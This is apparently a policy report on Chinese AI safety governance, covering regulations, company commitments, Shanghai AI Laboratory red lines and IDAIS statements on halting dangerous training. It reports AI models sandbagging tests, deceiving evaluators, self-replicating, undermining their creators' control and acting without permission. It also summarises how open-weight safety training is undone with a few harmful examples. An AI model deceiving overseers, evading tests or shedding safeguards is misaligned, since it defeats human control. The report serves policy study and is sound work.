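In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

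This is the most practical Chinese provision on loss of control, and it concerns agents that are already running. Blocking an agent from deleting a company's files stops that one action, but the model behind the agent stays in service and work on its successor continues. The guidelines also rely on the agent being interruptible, which TC260 questioned four months later. The committee evidently regards agents as the pressing problem, since its appendix on managing their risks is the longest of the three in Framework 3.0.

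Model filing has more force, because the CAC can use it to keep a finished model off the Chinese market. The filing system is based on the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which also let authorities order a company to suspend a service. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without filing.

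That exemption means the rules don't cover the recursive self-improvement that TC260 worries about in its preface. This would probably happen inside a laboratory, with one unreleased model helping to build the next, and might run through several generations before the company applied to launch a product. Filing also concentrates on political content, so a model could pass and still have dangerous abilities.

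The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes its first article on AI, Article 20. Guangming Online's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) ("The 'smarter' AI gets, the more cybersecurity must be 'online'") describes it as turning national AI strategy into a legal norm, and highlights its support for using AI to control AI's own risks. Article 20 gives regulators a firmer basis for supervision but doesn't create a procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

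Emergency plans might apply to an AI system that had already passed the filing process. The State Council added AI risks to its national emergency plan in 2025, and Framework 3.0 repeats Xi's call for an emergency response system. CNR says companies should also have their own emergency procedures for finding a problem, tracing its source and dealing with it. Officials could use these arrangements to disconnect a system during an incident. But an emergency plan usually takes effect after something has gone wrong, and a warning from a laboratory test would trigger it only if the government had decided in advance that it should.

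A general AI law would be the natural place to make that decision. In November 2025, senior officials at a conference in Wuzhen called for legal "red lines and high lines" for AI, and vice-minister of justice Li Mingzheng said that development and security must advance together, according to China Daily (2025). In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. The legislation is still at the research stage, so its contents are undecided.

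| Instrument | Status | What it could stop | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing by its own force | Advice on safe development |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Administrative guidelines | Improper actions by a running agent | Developers should prepare controls |
| Model filing | Binding | A public launch; authorities can also suspend a service | None on models kept from the public |
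| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding | No particular system | General basis for supervision |
| Emergency planning | Administrative | Possibly a running system, during an incident | No agreed warning sign |
| General AI law | Under study | Depends on the eventual text | Open |

Outside inspection is limited as well. Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and anticipate that outside researchers will test open models. China has not proposed independent monitors stationed inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated. An assessor hired by the developer can be useful, but a rule that could force the developer to give up a frontier model would need an assessor who doesn't depend on the developer for work.

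### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. He called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and control AI security risks. He also wanted the country to treat AI as a strategic industry, and called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

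*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("Minister of State Security: AI development brings six major risks"), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ, reproduces Chen's list of dangers. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. Advanced models could make cyber attacks cheap and automatic; Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Foreign spies could gather secrets more efficiently, while careless Chinese users fed sensitive data to foreign products. Countries with a technological lead could use export controls and closed models to hold others back. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could disrupt social order faster than the law adapts. Chen also thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown that AI was changing warfare.

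None of the six is an AI system escaping its operators' control. The closest is a remark, under espionage, that outsiders could remotely take over the device permissions of open-source agent tools, but this would be the act of a person. Chen's fear about Mythos was an attack on Chinese infrastructure. Reuters discussed his essay in its article about AI escaping human control, so a quick reader could wrongly conclude that the minister had endorsed that fear.

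Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), which translated the essay into French, concludes that the Party worries most about its own hold on politics. Chen lists political security first, which supports this conclusion. But he runs an intelligence service whose job is to find hostile states and spies, and he might leave laboratory accidents to other departments. His silence on loss of control shows that it was not prominent in his ministry's public case for AI security, but not that the leadership has dismissed the idea, which Xi had raised two months before.

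Chen's reasons for concern don't clearly support a halt. If the danger is that American models can break into Chinese networks, China could seek limits on such models, but it could also build equally strong ones for defence. His earlier call to advance development "without pause" suggests he would prefer to build them.

### Qiushi and the "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026, the Party journal Qiushi published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon far surpass human abilities. Readers disagree about how far the article signals policy. Any mention of the subject in Qiushi carries some weight, and the theme fits what TC260 wrote about self-acceleration in September. But an article in the journal does not by itself commit the leadership, as with Yu Xiaohui's piece on "self-evolution" in May.

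The more cautious reading seems better. Together with Framework 3.0, the article is good evidence that official Chinese publications may discuss runaway self-improvement. Showing that policy has changed would require firmer evidence, such as the same idea in a Politburo summary or a regulation on what laboratories must do when they observe runaway self-improvement.

Two weeks later, a People's Daily column, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Accelerate the building of a safe and controllable AI development system"), called safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development. A supporter of a halt could cite the word "precondition" to argue that safety and controllability must come first, although the column's title is a call to accelerate.

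## What have Chinese AI companies and laboratories promised, and would any promise stop a training run?

No Chinese law requires a developer to abandon a training run because of what the model can do, so for now any such duty would have to come from the companies' own promises. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai, made a promise that covers development as well as release, but two years later it still had not published the danger thresholds on which the promise depends. In their pledges inside China, companies have not promised to stop training. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has drawn up red lines that could work as capability triggers, but developers are not required to follow them.

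### The Industry Alliance commitments

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance published six voluntary safety commitments. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Its head is Yu Xiaohui, who later wrote in Qiushi about AI's "self-evolution". The first 17 signatories, according to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among them. Each signatory promises to:

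1. appoint a leader for AI safety and a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks throughout development and deployment;
2. have red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) examine each model before release or an update;
3. protect training data from deliberate contamination and customers' data from leaks;
4. monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for weaknesses and prepare for incidents;
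5. disclose its safety measures, and describe what its models can do and where they fall short;
6. research risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The promise to define baselines comes closest to a commitment to halt training, because it applies during development. A company could decide that a model able to copy itself breaches its baseline, and stop training. But each company chooses its own baseline and need not publish it, and the text has no rule for what happens to a model that fails. The requirement that baselines be "realistic" is also weak. In the Chinese wording of a 2025 revision, they should suit "actual needs", presumably the company's.

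Red-teaming before release comes too late to stop a training run. The red-teaming priorities are also mostly about reliability, such as how well a large model reasons, makes decisions and performs in fields like healthcare, finance and law. Biological weapons, self-replication and automated AI research do not appear in the commitments.

The revision came out at the World AI Conference in July 2025. CAICT led the drafting for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version added a seventh commitment, to international cooperation on safety and to narrowing the gap in access to AI. It also rewrote the commitment on frontier research, dropping the phrase "uncontrollable elements" and having companies promise to study and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. This shifted the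 focus from loss of control to misuse, just before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its own framework. The change may only reflect careless drafting, but it makes the revised commitments weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than the original ones.

Neither version includes a penalty or a duty to report to the government. CAICT said it would follow up through disclosure and testing, and in July 2025 DeepSeek and other companies disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments. Chinese law does require some reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that finds unlawful content must remove it, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and tell the authorities. This rule can require more training, but it gives no grounds for stopping a training run.

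### What the Seoul commitments add

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies, on 21 May 2024. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company is meant to publish a safety framework that describes how it will measure the risks of its frontier models and sets thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless reduced. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

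A threshold of this kind is a capability trigger if the company defines it by what the model can do. The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The company both sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
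|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A safety leader and a specialist team | Internal accountability, with enough resources |
| Danger level | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, defined so that a breach is detectable |
| If safeguards are not enough | No provision | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| Testing | Red-team before release or an update | Explain in the framework how the company measures risk |
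| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities and limits | A safety framework by the French summit of early 2025 |
| Outsiders | General oversight by "stakeholders"; since 2025, exchanges with other countries | More detail for governments, and an account of the part outsiders play in assessing risk |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones on organisation, testing and openness, but the Chinese drafters left out the provision that matters most for a halt, a duty to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is therefore only partly right to describe the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones.

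Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, other Chinese companies did not necessarily lack interest, since the organisers had approached several beforehand. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Chinese companies have a worse record of publishing safety policies than of signing commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, compares 12 published policies, none from a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Z.ai was by then about 16 months past its deadline for publishing one. Mistral, a French signatory, hadn't published one either.

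Without a framework, it is very hard to hold a company to the promise. Suppose Z.ai were training a model that had learned to break into power stations. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to stop if it couldn't bring the risk below its threshold. But nobody outside the company knows where that threshold is, or whether it has one, so Z.ai could keep training without visibly breaking its commitment.

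American companies have published thresholds and then weakened their commitments to act on them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause scaling whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Its 2026 policy makes any delay depend on what competitors do. OpenAI still promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta. A Chinese company that copied current American practice would therefore also copy the exception for competitors' actions, and companies in each country could cite those in the other as a reason to continue.

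### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies in defining what would count as too dangerous. The lab's *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It also proposes a yellow line, set below a red line, to warn developers when a model is getting close to the red one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need more rigorous proof of safety. The paper presents this as a complement to existing company policies such as Anthropic's.

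The laboratory turned the idea into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published version 2.0 in July 2026. In November, staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted it for models with downloadable weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the laboratory's definitions. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that calls for stronger safeguards. The red lines cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

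To place a model in relation to the lines, Tse and colleagues consider four things:

- the setting in which people will use the model;
- who or what might cause harm with it, including the model itself;
- which abilities the harm would require;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. This makes sense as risk analysis, because a model that knows a lot about viruses is less dangerous if, for example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check every order. But it would be awkward as an international trigger, because Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. American and Chinese assessors could run the same experiment, agree on the result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Finke's test for self-replication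 leaves less room for disagreement because it fixes a task and a number of successes in advance.

The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, or only to vetted users |
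| Red | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

The phrase "restricting development" comes closer to stopping a training run than anything else in these Chinese texts. The open-weight version specifies only a suspended release, so a company could comply fully while still training a red-zone model or using it internally to help build the next one.

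Tse and colleagues describe risk analysis before development, before deployment and after deployment. They also want developers to test again after any material change in training data, training methods, design or access to tools. Retesting could catch a danger between one stage of training and the next, but they set no schedule of checks during a long run, so a new ability might go unnoticed until the run ended.

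It is encouraging that Z.ai helped write the November framework, since it is the company that owed one under the Seoul commitments. But the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to following them. Z.ai would do much to meet its obligation if it published a short statement that it would apply the red lines to its own models and named who could order a halt.

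### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models against its red and yellow lines. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or for uncontrolled AI research and development. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, because they could change people's minds effectively. The report acknowledges that limits in its methods may have affected the accuracy of these assessments.

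Version 1.5 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026, concentrates on five areas: cyber attacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The laboratory made the cyber scenarios more complex and measured how well newly released models could persuade other models. For uncontrolled AI research, it studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools without supervision. It also tested countermeasures to these dangers.

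A capability trigger would need several of these tests, particularly those for self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. If Beijing ever wanted a trigger, a Chinese laboratory could do part of the work with its existing staff and methods.

The persuasion result shows that crossing a line has little effect unless someone enforces it. Under the framework, a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, but the laboratory cannot impose either on another company, particularly after that company has released the model.

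The findings can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, no model the laboratory tested had reached the yellow line for cyber attacks. Thirteen months later, Z.ai delayed publishing one of its own models because it considered the model too good at hacking to release right away.

### What companies have done since signing

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 and Mistral lowest with 0.33. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65, between Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. They also failed on existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

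These grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but an independent panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi, awarded the grades. The reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and said it had properly handled an incident in which its AI agents acted without permission. They credited Z.ai with useful preparations for incidents and some protection against dangers from models used internally.

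Outside audits are scarce everywhere. The reviewers found that almost no company, American or Chinese, obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

The panel harshly criticised Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which one passage of the index calls "complete passivity". The companies have a defence, since the Chinese state decides what they may launch, and a private company that announced its own theory of human extinction might not please the government. But because the filing rules exempt models in internal use, companies that wait for the regulator leave nobody responsible for those models.

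Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has personally gone further. The Future of Life Institute lists him as a signatory of its October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but no corporate leader at the other eight companies did. Z.ai still describes itself as having an "AGI mission", which is compatible with the statement if Zhang distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, as Zeng Yi does. But his signature doesn't bind Z.ai or its investors, and the company has not said at what point between AGI and superintelligence it would stop.

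### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai came closest to a halt on 14 August 2026, when it announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of turning real flaws into working attacks, it ranked behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

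During the delay, selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. The delay is a useful precedent because a Chinese company noticed a dangerous ability and publicly changed its plans, apparently without a government order.

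The delay was still very different from a capability trigger. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so the ability was a goal of the work rather than a warning sign that interrupted it. Training had ended before the delay began. Z.ai also announced the delay's length in advance and did not publicly name a result that would have extended it. Tse and colleagues, some of them Z.ai employees, say the company released the weights only after completing the safety evaluations. If so, the evaluations finished on schedule.

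Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The November framework sets a stricter standard for a full release. A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. In October Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyber attacks, largely because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Still, Z.ai could answer it by publishing what its partners found when they tried to remove the safeguards.

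Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source software for others. An open world, the company wrote, "must also have an open shield". Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. A blanket ban on releasing models that are good at hacking would have deprived the defenders of a tool they needed.

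### Why published weights complicate a halt

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or see how people use them. The model's trained-in safeguards remain, but they are weak. According to the research that Tse and colleagues review, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it. In one case, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model online for everyone else. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can restore what the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

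For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should face lower danger thresholds than closed ones. Testers can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they should judge an open model by the worst that a well-funded group could make it do. A closed model could then be found safe to deploy when an equally capable open model exceeded the threshold.

If China's leading companies keep publishing their weights and America's keep theirs private, a negotiated common capability trigger based on this reasoning would stop Chinese releases earlier than American ones. Beijing could easily see that as another American attempt to hold China back, even though people at a Chinese company helped write the argument. A trigger that applied to training, regardless of how companies release their models, would treat both sides more equally but ignore a real difference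 in risk.

The framework also gives companies a way to resist. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. A company some months behind the leaders can often say that its model adds little. This argument is weaker when the leaders restrict access to their most dangerous models, because publishing a model with similar abilities then makes them available to people who couldn't get them before. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can also build up over a series of releases, so that each one looks acceptable while the total danger keeps rising.

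A halt agreed after a model is published would still have some effect. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and running or retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Governments could watch large data centres and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope to remove dangerous versions. Neither step would stop a well-funded group that already had the files and its own chips. A pause on new training would also leave existing open models available for anyone to improve secretly.

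Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. They have a point about how the danger begins, since a closed model might also deceive its developer or copy itself to other machines. But open release makes the danger harder to end. One company can shut down a faulty closed model that has not escaped, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, each of them has to find out about the fault and agree to stop using it.

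Open weights make it easier to test whether a model has reached a capability trigger. Foreign testers can download a Chinese model and examine it directly, without needing access to a data centre or having to trust the developer's report. But they can do this only after the model is public, so a positive result could only justify stopping its successor.

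## Which red lines have Chinese scientists signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

Chinese scientists have endorsed firmer limits on AI than Chinese companies or the Chinese state have accepted. They have signed five joint statements since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings with foreign researchers. The Beijing statement of March 2024 lists five red lines, including one against AI that copies itself without human approval. Later statements add warning levels at which a developer might have to wait for permission to continue. The statements are not binding. When researchers at Fudan University reported that some models could copy themselves, no government or company had agreed on what should happen next.

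### Who signed

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The table lists the China-based signatories of the first four statements. Most of their job titles come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

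| Signatory | Post | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All four |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua professor, former president of Baidu | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai; lists differ on Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
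| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director, BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
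| Edward Tian | Chairman, China Broadband Capital | Beijing |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Jie | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Professor, Tsinghua | Shanghai |
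| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at CAICT, the government think tank | Shanghai |
| Hu Naying | CAICT | Shanghai |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Shanghai |

The Chinese contingent grew from four at the first meeting to thirteen in Beijing and fifteen in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba is on these lists.

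### Ditchley, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability and require independent audits. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. This is the clearest shutdown requirement in the series, though nobody could carry it out fully for an open-weight model.

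All four conveners signed the same text, but in their remarks in CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, only the two Western scientists argued for stopping any developer. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" a system, and Russell said that developers who couldn't do so should not be allowed to build it. Zhang Ya-Qin asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together for AI's "safe progress".

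### The five Beijing red lines

Five months later, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group met in Beijing and wrote down what the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five, and the signatories expected to add more:

1. Replication or improvement: a system should be unable to copy itself or raise its own abilities unless people expressly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts, as well as making an exact copy.
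2. Power-seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its ability or likelihood of crossing the other lines.

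Some of these red lines would be easier to test than others. The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so testers could look for a breach before release. The one on power-seeking limits what a system does, and somebody would have to decide when a gain in influence was undue. For weapons, testers would need to compare what people can do with and without the model.

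The replication red line would still let a laboratory use one model to help build a stronger one, provided that its staff approved and took part in the work. It would therefore permit much of the recursive self-improvement that worries TC260, the standards committee behind China's safety framework, at least until the staff's role became a formality.

The fifth red line, on deception, matters for the other four because tests for them can be unreliable if a model deceives its evaluators. TC260 has since cited reports of models that recognised a test and underperformed on purpose. If a model could do this reliably, a test that found no ability to replicate or carry out cyberattacks would be very weak evidence that the model lacked it.

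To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of computing or capability. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line, perhaps through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Read strictly, this requirement would prohibit systems with the five named faults until they were shown to be safe, but it would not prohibit superintelligence as a class. The signatories didn't say whether developers had to show safety before training or only before release.

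Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed the red lines as individuals. Nine months later, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business joined the domestic safety commitments, which mention neither self-replication nor biological weapons.

### Venice, September 2024

In Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added early-warning thresholds to the Beijing list, which had no stage between acceptable and forbidden. These thresholds are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would need a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

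This is the closest Chinese scientists have come at these meetings to defining a capability trigger that applies to training. Testers would measure an ability, and the developer would then have to wait for approval. But the signatories only suggested the rule and set no thresholds. Futurism, a technology news site, criticized the statement at the time as relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise.

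Other demands covered emergencies and verification. Governments would agree on "tripwires", incident reports and contingency plans. Automatic checks would shut down a model running outside the conditions its safety case covered. Researchers would develop ways for states to verify each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs, through audits, software records and perhaps mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, but they didn't say how anyone would identify such a model before building it.

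The Venice statement may have had some influence in China. Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory signed it in September, and later that year the laboratory proposed its very similar yellow line, although company policies such as Anthropic's could also have been a model.

### Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists were describing deception as something that had already happened, citing cases in which existing systems had undermined their creators' attempts to control them. According to IDAIS, they asked for mandatory safety evaluations with monitoring before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They emphasized verification more than they had in Beijing. But the new lines were to cover actions that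 AI must never take, and inspectors may discover a forbidden action only after it has happened.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, a government think tank, signed in Shanghai. In the same month, CAICT led the revision of the Chinese companies' safety commitments that dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements". Evidently, their signing did not lead CAICT to include the scientists' concerns in the revised commitments.

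The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with AI misuse. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. The declaration's full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely.

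They proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for hacking ability. A model that reached a threshold would be tested before deployment and its release delayed, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay need not be permanent, and they considered it particularly important for open-weight models. Trusted defenders would get the model first so that they could fix weaknesses. Four months later, Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, but without the compact.

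On biology, the signatories asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and filters on dangerous training data. They also wanted tiers of official oversight, like the safety levels of biological laboratories, so that developers would not make the most serious judgements alone.

In the 2024 Beijing red lines, the scientists said that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. But in the London text two years later, they reported that frontier systems outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and that controlled studies had found AI gave substantial help with virology protocols. They also wrote that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They did not say whether any model had crossed the weapons or cyberattack line, although a working system of red lines would require someone to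 decide this.

### Prohibition, trigger, shutdown or verification

The table below sorts the demands by what they would require. Some fit more than one column, and these appear where they would have the most effect.

| Statement | Prohibition | Capability trigger | Shutdown duty | Verification measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | None specified | None separate from shutdown | Terminate a system and its copies if it crosses a red line | Registration, audits |
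| Beijing 2024 | Five red lines, with the burden of proof on developers | None | None; governments gain means to limit operation | Registration, international audit tied to market access |
| Venice 2024 | Long-term regime against models that risk global catastrophe | Tripwires; safety case before deployment and possibly before further training | Automatic shutdown outside approved conditions | Incident reports, audits, checks between states |
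| Shanghai 2025 | Red lines for actions AI must never take | None | None | Evaluations, monitoring, international body |
| London 2026 | None | Testing and delayed release above a hacking threshold | None | National testing capacity, tiered oversight, shared threat data |

A few demands fit none of the columns, such as safe-by-design research, DNA screening and the Beijing statement's request that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

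Chinese scientists have therefore signed statements supporting both kinds of halt, prohibitions and triggers, in some form. The prohibitions cover particular abilities or actions, except for the regime against catastrophic models that the Venice statement proposes for the distant future. The triggers are more practical, but only the Venice proposal could interrupt training. The London compact would apply only after a company had finished a model, much as China's existing filing rules do.

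### What happened when researchers reported a breach

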